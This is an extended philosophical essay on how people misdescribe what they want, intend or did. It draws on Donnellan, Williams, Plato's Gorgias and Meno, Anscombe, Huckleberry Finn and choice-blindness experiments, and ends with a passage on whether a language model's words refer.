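Much of the worry about self-knowledge comes from confusing the ability to say which thought one is having with the ability to explain what that thought involves. The patient correctly reports his thought when he says, "I'm afraid my arthritis has spread to my thigh." If we then asked him what arthritis is, he might wrongly say that it is a painful inflammation of the joints and limbs, but his report of the fear would still be right.

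Sawyer makes a related distinction between grasping a concept and being able to give a correct account of it. The man with the strange theory about sofas fully grasps the concept, because he can tell sofas from other things, but his account of them is false. The patient only partially grasps the concept of arthritis, because he applies the word to a condition in his thigh. Even so, he can think about arthritis and know that he is doing so.

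Davidson suggests that we are tempted to expect more because we wrongly picture thoughts as objects in front of the mind, with nothing about them hidden from the person who has them. If that picture were right, someone who couldn't tell a thought about arthritis from one about tharthritis would not know which he was having. Burge can reject the picture too, even though Davidson rejects his account of the patient.

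So we can't always replace a person's word with that person's explanation of it. Suppose the patient tells his daughter he is afraid that his arthritis has spread. She asks what he means by "arthritis", and he gives his mistaken definition. If she substitutes that definition for the word, she will conclude that he is afraid of having a painful inflammation in his joints or limbs. But he has had one in his wrists for years, and the doctor's news that arthritis occurs only in the joints wouldn't show that he had no such inflammation in his thigh.

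## The book beside the table and the petrol in the gin bottle: misdescribed objects of orders and desires

People who misdescribe what they want may get the wrong thing, especially if someone else fetches it. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan considers the order "Bring me the book on the table." Suppose the speaker has a certain book in mind and thinks it is on the table, but it is beside the table and there is no book on the table. The listener can bring that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. If it is, the listener has carried out the order, although no book fitted the description.

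Now suppose someone has told the speaker that there is a book on a prized antique table, where nobody should put anything. The speaker gives the same order, and again there is no book on the table, but this time nobody can obey. Fetching a book from the floor would not count, because the speaker had no book in mind except whichever one was on the table. Donnellan says that an order to bring Smith's murderer is also impossible to obey if Smith had no murderer and the speaker is not thinking of a particular suspect.

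An order may not fully reveal what the person giving it wants, though. If the antique table is bare, nobody can obey the order, but the owner already has what the order was for, a bare table. If the informant mistook a cigar box for a book, bringing the box would not obey the order, but the owner would surely want it off the table. So the owner could drop "book" from the order but not "on the table", while the speaker who had a certain book in mind could drop "on the table", and perhaps "book" too if the thing turned out to be a bound set of magazines.

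### Does he want what is in the bottle?

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a certain bottle is gin, when it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it.

Williams starts from a simple model in which people have a reason to do something if it serves one of their desires. In one version, the action must really serve the desire, so the man has no reason to drink the petrol. In the other, he only has to believe that it will, so he does have a reason.

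Each version has something in its favour. It would be very odd to tell someone that this man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. But if he does drink it, we can explain that he did so because he wanted gin and believed this was gin. Williams points out that the explanation has the same form whether or not the belief is true.

We could therefore decide to say that the man has a reason after all. Williams thinks this would be a mistake, because reasons are also supposed to tell us what it is rational for someone to do, and not only why they did it. His answer is that a desire gives a person no reason to do something in either of two situations:

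- The person has the desire only because of a false belief.
- The person is wrong to think that the action would help to satisfy the desire.

Either condition can apply to the man with the bottle, depending on how we describe his desire. If he wants gin, he is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle would satisfy his desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, drinking the petrol would satisfy his desire, but he has that desire only because he thinks the bottle contains gin. Either way, he has no reason to drink the petrol. Williams adds that drinking it would still be rational relative to his false belief.

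If we are explaining why the man reaches for the bottle, it seems right to say that he wants to drink what is in it. But a host who knew about the petrol and poured him a glass could not say, "I gave him what he wanted." The man's desire for the contents comes from his desire for gin, and it will disappear as soon as he smells the petrol. We need to know about the bottle to predict his next movement, but we also need to know that he wants gin if we are trying to help him.

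A desire can also give people reasons they don't know about. Suppose a second bottle, labelled "vinegar", contains gin. On Williams's account, the man may well have a reason to drink from it, although he would never think of doing so. But the unknown fact has to be fairly closely connected with what he is doing. If the only gin were in a stranger's cellar across town, it would be more natural to say that he would have a reason to go there if he knew about it.

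### Tyrants who do not do what they want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates applies a similar distinction to a person's whole way of life. A young admirer of rhetoric called Polus envies orators and tyrants for their power to kill or banish anyone they like. Socrates replies that such people do what seems best to them but not what they want. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who takes unpleasant medicine wants to be healthy and does not want the medicine for itself. Similarly, a merchant who goes on a dangerous voyage wants the wealth it will bring.
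2. In general, when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the other thing, and it is always something good.
3. So a tyrant who has someone killed, thinking it will be better for himself, wants to do this if it is beneficial and does not want to if it is harmful.
4. If the killing is in fact bad for the tyrant, he does what seems best to him but not what he wants.

Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, finds an ambiguity in the third step. A tyrant might agree that "If it doesn't benefit me, I don't want to do it", meaning that he won't want to do it if he doesn't expect to benefit. Socrates needs him to mean that if the killing won't in fact benefit him, he doesn't want to do it now, whatever he expects. The man with the bottle could say "If that isn't gin, I don't want it" with the same ambiguity. It doesn't follow that he has no desire for the stuff in the bottle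 while he still thinks it is gin.

Plato may not have meant the argument as a theory of desire. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, argues that Socrates is not committed to the claim that everyone desires the good, and uses it as a convenient premise because most people would accept it. But Socrates defends a version of the claim in Plato's *Meno*.

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno defines virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates objects that everyone desires good things, so the desire cannot be what makes some people virtuous. Meno answers that some people desire bad things, some thinking they are good and others knowing they are bad. Socrates argues that nobody desires what they know is bad, because they would know that it would harm them and make them miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. That leaves the people who mistake bad things for good ones. In W.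 R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates says that they "are really desiring the good".

### Pepper, heiresses and the real good

Interpreters disagree about what Socrates means by this. Gerasimos Santas, whose view Barney explains, compares these people to a diner who wants pepper but reaches for the salt. Santas calls the pepper the intended object of the diner's action, since it fits the description the diner would give, and the salt the actual object, since it is what we see the diner going for. On this reading, someone who mistakes a bad thing for a good one desires the good, because the good is the intended object even though the actual object is bad.

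The distinction explains how Socrates can say that people who pursue bad things desire good ones. But as Barney points out, Socrates gives no reason for describing a desire only by its intended object. Oedipus wanted to marry Queen Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. In some contexts it would be correct and informative to say that he wanted to marry his mother.

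The order about the book raises a different problem for Santas's terms. The speaker would say, "I want the book on the table," but the book he wants is beside it. If the intended object had to fit his description, that book could not be the intended object, and bringing it would be a mistake like passing the salt. So Santas's distinction suits a desire for pepper, which any pepper would satisfy, but we can't use it for every desire without first asking whether the person has a particular thing in mind.

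Terry Penner and Christopher Rowe reject Santas's interpretation. They think Socrates means that people always desire what is really good, even if they have a false idea of what that is. In *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (2006), Wolfsdorf quotes Penner's argument about parents who want what is best for their children. Only an "exceptionally obtuse parent" would think it very likely that their own opinion of what is best is correct. Penner argues that parents want what really is best, even if it differs from what they think is best, and asks why the same shouldn't be true of what people want for themselves.

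Wolfsdorf uses an example about marriage to show how far Penner's view differs from Santas's. Suppose marrying an heiress really would make John happy, and he wants to marry one. He believes Mary is an heiress, but she isn't. On Santas's sort of view, John wants to marry Mary, because she seems to him to be an heiress, but on Penner's view he doesn't, because marrying her would not make him truly happy. This result depends partly on Penner's view, which he thinks Socrates shares, that an action's consequences are part of what makes it the action it is. So a marriage to Mary that leaves John unhappy is not the action he wanted to perform.

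Penner and Rowe also appeal to details of the dialogue, saying that Meno surely doesn't define virtue as the desire for things that merely seem good. Wolfsdorf answers that what matters is how Socrates understands desire, whatever Meno has in mind at the start. Barney is closer to Penner and Rowe on this point. Meno had said that people desire bad things when they mistake them for good ones, so to refute him, Socrates has to show that these people, too, desire what is really good.

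Whatever Plato meant, Penner's point about parents seems right. A mother who wants the best school for her son wants the school that is best, not the one she believes to be best. If she chooses a bad school by mistake, she has not got what she wanted. But this doesn't show that she never wanted him to go there. She filled in the forms and was delighted when he got a place, and the obvious explanation is that she wanted him to go to that school because she thought it was the best. Santas can accept that she wanted the school that was really best, because "the best school" is the description she would give. Penner and Rowe also claim that she did not want the one she chose, but the argument about parents gives us no reason to believe that.

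Barney has a similar worry about Archelaus, a murderous king of Macedonia whom Polus admires. If Archelaus doesn't want to kill his rivals, why does he do it? Socrates would say that he does it because it seems best to him. But then "seeming best" does everything that a desire normally does, and it is hard to see why we shouldn't call it a desire.

On Penner's view, Archelaus has a standing desire for the good, whatever that may turn out to be, and a false belief that killing his rivals will secure it. Together these can explain the killings without a separate desire to kill. Barney agrees that some desires have this form. Someone can want to go to the best restaurant in Chinatown without any idea which one it is. But she finds it implausible that all our desires have this form, or that they are all really a single desire for the good. If they were, even the man with the bottle would not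 want gin as such. He would want the good and believe that gin was a way to get it, so if the gin were bad for him, he would not want the gin either.

For Penner and Rowe, the good is rather like water in Putnam's account, since people can want it without knowing its nature. Chafets defends such an interpretation in a dissertation on the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, describing the ultimate object of desire as a real thing in the world, whether or not we grasp what it is. But people who don't know what water is have samples of it and can defer to chemists. It is less clear what would connect Archelaus with the real good, since he has no agreed samples of it and would not defer to Socrates.

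Barney suggests a more modest reading. When we want something because it seems good to us, we are trying to get something that really is good, just as someone who wants an apple wants a real apple. If we choose something bad, we have failed in that aim, but we still wanted the thing we chose. On this reading, Archelaus does in one sense want to kill his rivals, and Socrates is pointing out that killing them falls short of what Archelaus most deeply wants. This seems the most useful reading for attributing goals, because it lets us say both why someone acted and how the action went wrong by their own standards.

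### Keeping the thing or keeping the description

The man with the bottle and the person who asked for the book have both misdescribed something, but they would respond differently to learning the truth. If we told the speaker that the book was beside the table, they would say, "Yes, that one", and drop the words "on the table". If we told the man that the bottle held petrol, he would no longer want the bottle but would still want gin.

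The agents' words and behaviour before the correction would not have shown the difference between the two cases. Each agent sincerely describes what they want while trying to get a particular object that doesn't fit the description. An observer who always trusted the description would bring the speaker the wrong book, or none. Always going by the object instead would mean pouring the drinker a glass of petrol.

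These cases suggest three questions to ask before saying what an agent's goal is. They are a new construction, not an established test, and neither Donnellan, Williams nor the interpreters of Plato put them forward:

1. What would count as success?
2. What would the agent do once corrected?
3. What would the agent do if something else fitted the description?

What would count as success is the satisfaction condition of the desire or order, which is what we are trying to find out. Sometimes the purpose makes this obvious, as when someone wants an antique table cleared. When it isn't obvious, the other two questions provide evidence. The question about correction is a version of Kripke's withdrawal test, applied to what people pursue instead of what they say. The last question introduces a rival object, like the pig hidden under the straw in the zoo case. Suppose there is a cookery book on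 the table and the novel the speaker has in mind is beside it. If someone brings the cookery book, the speaker will say it is the wrong one.

The table applies the questions to the cases so far and to a new version of John's story. In this version, John has fallen in love with Mary and still believes she is an heiress, but he would not marry anyone without money.

| Case | What would count as success? | What would the agent do once corrected? | What if something else fitted the description? |
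|---|---|---|---|
| The book beside the table | Getting the book the speaker has in mind | Ask for the same book in other words | Refuse the other book |
| The book on the antique table | Having nothing on the table | Withdraw the order if the table is bare | Want whatever book is there removed |
| The petrol in the gin bottle | Drinking gin | Leave the bottle and look for gin | Accept gin from another bottle |
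| The tyrant, if Socrates is right | Getting what is really good for him | Stop killing his rivals | Choose whatever is really good |
| John, who loves Mary but insists on money | Marrying Mary, it seems | Leave Mary | Turn down another heiress |

In each of the first four rows, the answers agree. The speaker wants a certain book, and the others want whatever meets a certain condition. But John's answers conflict. He would leave Mary if he learned that she had no money, just as the drinker would put down the bottle, which suggests that he wants any heiress. Yet he would not be interested in a real heiress if he were introduced to one, which suggests that he wants Mary.

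One explanation is that John does want to marry Mary in particular, but only because he believes she is rich. This is the first of the two situations in which Williams says a desire gives no reason to act. John would then be like the buyer who wanted the *Marianne* but lost interest on learning she wasn't a sloop. So we have to see whether people look for a replacement when they learn the truth, as well as what they give up. John doesn't look for another heiress the way the drinker looks for another bottle.

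John may instead want a combination, to marry Mary *and* to marry money, so that marrying her would fulfil only half of his desire. To decide between these explanations, we could imagine that he marries her and finds out a year later that she isn't rich. He might say, "I got what I wanted, but I wouldn't have wanted it if I'd known." Or he might say that he never got what he wanted. As with Kripke's speakers who have mixed motives, perhaps nothing about John before the wedding settles which answer would be right.

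### How much to correct

Correcting the tyrant is harder than correcting the man with the bottle, who is wrong about one simple fact and can discover his mistake by sniffing. Barney notes that a tyrant's mistakes about what is valuable may form a network, and that he would probably resist correction. Socrates would have to change much of what Archelaus cares about before Archelaus gave up killing his rivals. It would then be hard to say whether the correction had revealed what Archelaus wanted all along or had given him a new desire.

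Philosophers who explain reasons by what people would want in better circumstances face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reports that they disagree about which circumstances matter. Some ask what a person would want with full information, or at least without relevant false beliefs. Others ask what the person would want if they reasoned faultlessly from their existing motives, or even if they were ideally virtuous. Ideal virtue is too strong a condition for our purpose, because an ideally virtuous Archelaus's choices would show what a virtuous person wants, not what he wanted when he had his rivals killed.

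Even careful reasoning from one's own motives can change them. Williams observes that someone who imagines more vividly what a plan would involve may lose the desire to carry it out. Suppose the man is given his gin, but before he drinks it a friend persuades him to think about tomorrow's headache, and he decides to have plain tonic instead. We should not conclude that he never wanted gin. To find out what someone wants, we should therefore correct only their false belief about the object and leave the rest of their outlook as it is.

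Williams recalls Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he should become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to join the army. Even if his family knew this, they would still claim that he has a reason to join. Williams thinks claims of this kind, which don't depend on the person's motivations, are probably all false. Suppose Archelaus understood exactly what the killings would do to him and still preferred to carry them out. If we still said that he did not really want to, we would be in much the same position as Owen's family, treating what we think he ought to want as what he does want.

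The question about rivals needs care as well, because people often accept substitutes. The man might accept whisky if there were no gin, but that wouldn't mean he had wanted whisky. If the speaker who asked for the book would be content with a different copy of the same novel, the speaker probably wanted to read the novel and had that copy in mind only because it was nearby. If it contained the speaker's own notes, another copy would not do. One can test this by offering both copies at once, since someone who is indifferent between them is unlikely to have wanted one in particular.

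We can test all of this on someone who is present and willing to be corrected. Often, though, we can only ask people what they *would* do, and their answers may be wrong. John might sincerely say that he would marry Mary even if she had no money, then leave her when he found out that she had none.

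## The wrong button, Huckleberry Finn and the swapped photograph: misdescribing one's own aims

John was wrong about what he would do if Mary turned out to have no money. People can also be wrong about what they are doing right now, or about why they did something a minute ago. If we ask them about it, they may only repeat the mistake.

### The shopping list and the button

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man going round town with a shopping list, and a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may match word for word. If the man has "butter" on his list but comes home with margarine, changing the word on the list wouldn't correct his mistake, because the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word. Philosophers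 now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

Anscombe thinks that what people say about their own actions can be like the shopping list. Someone says "Now I press button A" and presses button B. (British public telephones of the time had two such buttons, one to speak to whoever had answered and the other to get one's money back.) The statement is false, but the caller would normally say "Wrong button" and press A, rather than say "I see, I'm pressing button B." Anscombe borrows a remark from Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, and calls this a mistake of performance, not of judgement.

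This is why the false statement still expresses the caller's intention. By making it, the caller sets a standard for the action, and pressing B is a mistake only by that standard. An onlooker who said "You are pressing button A" would simply have misreported what happened.

The caller also didn't need to watch the finger before speaking. Anscombe holds that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation". *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces this idea to Wittgenstein's example of knowing how one's limbs are arranged. A caller who looked first would be less likely to name the wrong button, but would be speaking from observation, as the detective does, and we would learn less about what the caller was trying to do.

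Sometimes the list is at fault. Anscombe says that if she went out in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her shopping list and came home without it, nobody would think she had made a mistake in performance. She should have known she couldn't get it there.

### One act, several descriptions

A caller with a clumsy finger may aim at button A and hit B. Another caller may misread the labels, mistake B for A, and hit the button she aims at. The second caller did mean to press *that button*, but only because she believed it was A, just as the drinker wanted what was in the bottle only because he believed it was gin.

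On Anscombe's view, this caller's act was intentional under the description "pressing that button" but not under the description "pressing button B". Hunter notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson accepted this part of Anscombe's account, although he broke with much of the rest. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, intentional under the first three but not the fourth, because the person had no idea that a prowler was there.

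Oedipus killed a man where three roads met, and the man was his father. Smith (2012), answering a reader's question about whether Oedipus intended to kill his father, suggests that an intention consists at least partly of the content the person would use to express it. By that standard, Oedipus intended to kill the man in front of him but not his father. He still killed his father by doing something he intended to do.

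A description of what an agent did intentionally must be true of the act. The caller didn't press button A, so pressing it can't be something the caller did intentionally, but it can still be what the caller intended. Davidson makes a similar point about misreading a sign. Nobody misreads a sign on purpose, but misreading is still something a person does, because the person is trying to read the sign correctly.

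Agents may also do something intentionally without being able to say that they are doing it. Davidson imagines a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, so he would say only that he is trying. If the pressure is reaching it, he is making ten copies intentionally.

### Huck calls it weakness

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn knows that he is helping Jim, a runaway slave, to escape. He is wrong about what kind of act this is, and probably about why he does it. Huck sets off in a canoe meaning to report Jim, and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "white". He explains to the reader that he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

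This account fits poorly with what happens next. When the men decide to look for themselves, Huck begs them to help his sick father and lets them conclude that he has smallpox, so they keep well away from the raft. Someone who had merely lost his nerve is unlikely to have thought of this trick.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a contest between sympathy and what he calls a "bad morality", meaning one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. Huck learned his principles in rural Missouri, where owning a slave was just one kind of ownership, and it has not occurred to him to question them. So turning Jim in "presents itself clearly to Huck as the right thing to do". Bennett finds arguments only on the side of Huck's conscience, such as that Jim belongs to a woman who never did Huck any harm. Huck has only his feelings for Jim on the other side,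 but he acts on them. He notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time" from then on, without concluding that his principles were wrong.

Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck has good reasons. During their days on the raft, he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and this makes him unwilling to betray Jim even though he has never put it into words. Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* gives her term for the case, "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, usually by doing something bad, but Huck does something good when he acts against his.

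Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right action if they did it in response to the features that make it right. She adds, in a passage quoted in MIT lecture notes (2009), that the agent's concern must be for "what is in fact morally relevant", not for what the agent takes morality to be. The notes call this a concern for morality de re. Huck can have this concern while believing morality requires him to hand Jim over, just as the zoo visitor can intend to photograph the aardvark while believing it is a pig.

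James Montmarquet objects that Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim, and so can't be acting on that belief. Given his upbringing, we may not blame him for lacking it, but that doesn't mean we should credit him with acting on it. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies that Huck's case shows how many of our everyday moral responses to other people don't depend on beliefs about what we ought to do. Someone who grabs a stranger's child out of the path of a car doesn't depend on such a belief, but would approve of the act if asked about it afterwards, whereas Huck believes he ought not to help Jim.

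It is also unclear whether Huck was responding to the features that made helping Jim right. Late in the novel, he sees a crowd tar and feather two swindlers, one of whom has sold Jim back into captivity, and he feels sick and sorry for them. Perhaps Huck can't bear to see anyone suffer, which would fit Bennett's reading better than Arpaly's. Arpaly could answer that cruelty to swindlers is also wrong, so Huck is responding to a moral reason here too. To decide between the two readings, we would need to know what Huck would have done for a runaway he had never met, or for Jim if giving him up would not have hurt him.

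But Bennett, Arpaly and Montmarquet mainly disagree about Huck's reasons and how much credit he deserves. They can agree that he was trying to protect Jim and that "weakness" is a bad description of this. We are less likely here than with Archelaus to mistake what someone ought to want for what he does want, because Huck goes on protecting Jim and eventually decides to rescue him again even though he expects to go to hell for it.

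### Stockings and detergents

Twain shows his readers more of Huck's motives than Huck himself can see. Psychologists need another way to check the reasons real people give. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, did this by changing something that might influence a choice and then asking people what had influenced them.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

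In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. Those who had seen "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the average share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

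Some of those reasons may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without the cue, then about half of the 20% who gave it would probably have done so anyway. We can't tell which students those were, so we can't say that any particular student's reason was false. In the stockings study, a shopper who said "This pair feels softer" may have been telling the truth about how it felt, even if it felt softer only because it came last. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they studied may not have been sufficient to produce the choices, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

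Their explanation is that people giving reasons for a choice often judge what would plausibly have caused a choice of that kind, without consulting any memory of how they made it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on a job applicant and varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment.

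The readers reported very accurately how each factor had affected their judgment of the applicant's intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 between reported and actual effects), but outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). The readers' reports of what had affected how much they liked her had a correlation of −0.31 with the actual effects, and the outsiders did about as well. So even an accurate explanation may come from common knowledge about people rather than special access to one's own mind. Each correlation covers only five factors, though, and critics who reanalysed the study found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

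Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. They accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and that a person may know whether he or she was pursuing a particular intention. The shopper was trying to pick the best stockings and would have said so. Her mistake, if she made one, was about why she settled on that pair. (Burge's account of self-knowledge doesn't help her here, since it concerns what a thought is about and not what caused it.)

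### Defending the other photograph

To catch someone giving a false reason, an experimenter has to know what that person actually chose. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present their method as a way to take up Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no experimental programme had continued.

In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Each participant saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick with hidden cards to hand over the other photograph.

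Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when their remarks in later interviews are included. Overall, they were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very little alike. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps but still missed most of them. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness". In the later interviews, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said that they would have noticed a swap.

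When participants explained a choice they had not made, raters found their reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature can't have been why they chose her. Others mentioned a feature that only the original face had. For example, one participant, looking at a solemn face, said, "I chose her because she smiled."

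This resembles the case of Kaplan, who pointed at Agnew's picture believing that it was Carnap's. The participant thinks the woman in the photograph is the woman they chose. Their remark may be true if "her" means the woman they chose, but it is false if "her" means the woman in the photograph. The remark about dark hair is false on either reading, because the participant chose neither woman for her dark hair.

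Most explanations were less revealing. "She has a nice face" could describe either photograph, so the participant might have remembered this reason or made it up on the spot. Because participants explained real and swapped choices so similarly, Johansson and colleagues consider the radical suggestion that people usually make up their reasons for real choices too. But a remembered reason and an invented one can sound alike, so the similarity does little to support the suggestion.

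The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In an experiment by Hall (2010), people tasted or smelled two products and chose one. They then explained their choice while sampling the product again, but it had been swapped for the other one. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

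### Who really missed the swap?

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 people. For one of each person's three swaps, they changed how they asked about the choice. The interviewer left the photograph face down and helped the participant relive the moment of choosing, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?" The interviewer never asked why the participant had made the choice. After at least 17 minutes of this, the participant turned the photograph over.

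Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after the usual question. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes with help. The interviewers knew which photographs had been swapped, which could have affected the result, although the team checked that they gave no hints about the faces.

A more important difficulty is that the guided participants spent a long time recalling the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one, while the others saw the wrong face as soon as they started to explain. So the interviews may have helped people remember whom they had chosen, which is enough to detect a swap, without showing them why. The guided participants did describe how they had looked at and compared the faces, but the researchers could not check whether those descriptions were accurate.

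Other critics suspect that people miss fewer swaps than it seems, because they may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this on a computer. In the first experiment, 41 people judged which of two colour photographs had received the higher rating in a competition, then had five seconds to look at the picture they had supposedly chosen before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the swaps, they picked out 115 of 135 unreported ones, and rarely picked out a picture that had not been swapped.

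Ten of the 41 had not reported any swaps at the time, but all of them later said they had noticed. Nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing them anyway. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps and then calmly explained choices they had never made. These people were not blind to their choices. Like the man who asks after "the king" while believing him to be a usurper, they used a description they didn't believe because the situation seemed to call for it.

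The participants' pupils also widened more when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap. This shows that they had registered the difference at some level. But pupils can widen in response to a surprise that the person never consciously notices, so the participants' later answers are better evidence that they knew about the swap.

The result was weaker for faces. A second experiment tested 23 people with black-and-white photographs of women. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time, and about a quarter of all swaps went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, also found much less blindness than the original study when people made evaluative choices about faces. The table shows how widely the results vary.

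| Experiment | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps reported at the time or later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | 26% at most |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, usual question | 10% | 33% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, guided interview | 32% | 80% |
| Sauerland, faces | 73% | 79% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, faces | 60% | 72% |

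The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show which figure is typical. For example, the 2025 experiments each had eight swaps instead of three, and people became more likely to report a swap as the experiment went on. In the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people also reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, perhaps because they were more willing to blame the experimenter than themselves.

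Some people do seem to miss the swaps, though. Johansson and colleagues expected most participants to spot them immediately if told to look for them, but Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that the effect persists even with that instruction, which would be hard to explain by politeness. So the later work gives us good reason to doubt that participants missed 74% or more of the swaps, but not to doubt that people sometimes sincerely defend a choice they never made.

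### A real aim, or one made up afterwards

The caller who pressed B wanted to press A, and Huck wanted to protect Jim. Both had an aim and misdescribed what they were doing about it. The participant who praised the dark hair confabulated, which means sincerely reporting an aim or reason that one never had. We can correct Huck's description and get a truer account of what he wanted, but we have to discard the participant's reason altogether, and we may have no other to replace it.

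The shopper with the stockings belongs partly in each group. She wanted the best pair and chose the one on the right. She may have made up only the reason connecting her aim to her choice.

We can't tell from a sincere tone which kind of mistake someone has made, since the raters heard no difference in confidence between explanations of real choices and of swapped ones. We learn more from what the person did before anyone asked for an explanation. The participant had already pointed at the blonde woman, and Huck had already sent the slave hunters away. If Huck had told us he cared about Jim but had never done anything for him, we would have much less reason to believe him.

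We can also ask where the details of an explanation came from. The dark hair came from a photograph that the participant was asked to justify only after choosing, whereas the smile came from the one they had actually chosen. With the stockings, an experimenter could make one pair actually softer and move it from the right of the table to the left. If people kept choosing that pair, softness would explain their choices better than position. This would show what influences people in general, but it might not settle why one shopper chose as she did.

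Comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses also helps us judge how much evidence the explanations provide. If a stranger who knows only the situation would give the same reason, the person's own report adds little evidence that this was the reason, even if it is true. A report is more informative when it includes something that a stranger could not have guessed and that we can check. The participant who remembered a smile while looking at a solemn face gave such a report.

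Correction is a good test for the caller, who will go back and press A. It is less reliable for confabulation, because explaining a choice may change what a person wants. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes earlier experiments in which people who received false feedback about their choices came to prefer what they had not chosen, and some shifted their political attitudes. Suppose we show the participant both faces again and they pick the dark-haired woman. They may sincerely prefer her by then, but that would tell us very little about which woman they preferred ten minutes earlier, when they pointed at the other one.

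## The name in a language model's output: reference and self-description without settled intentions

The shopper with the stockings and the participants with the photographs wanted things, even when their explanations were false. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has any wants or intentions behind its words. A language model is a program that engineers have adjusted to fit a vast collection of human writing, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in responding to people.

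Suppose a model produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this. The sentence might be about Peano and false, about Gödel under the wrong name and true, or about no one.

### Ants, a student and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two other ways the sentence could appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like those words. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, but the ants' trail isn't about anyone, even though a passer-by could read it as a sentence.

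In the example, Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short, false sentence crediting him with the proof. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, through the kind of chain that connected Kripke's student with Gödel. True beliefs about Peano can't explain the difference, because apart from trivial ones, such as that people call this man "Peano", the only thing Luke believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

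Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer even though the model has had contact only with text. A common objection is that a model that has never tasted an apple can't use the word "apple" to refer to apples. They reply that the people who wrote the text used "Peano" to refer to Peano, whether or not a reader could discover this. If a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, then the name in its output refers to him, and the sentence is a false one about Peano.

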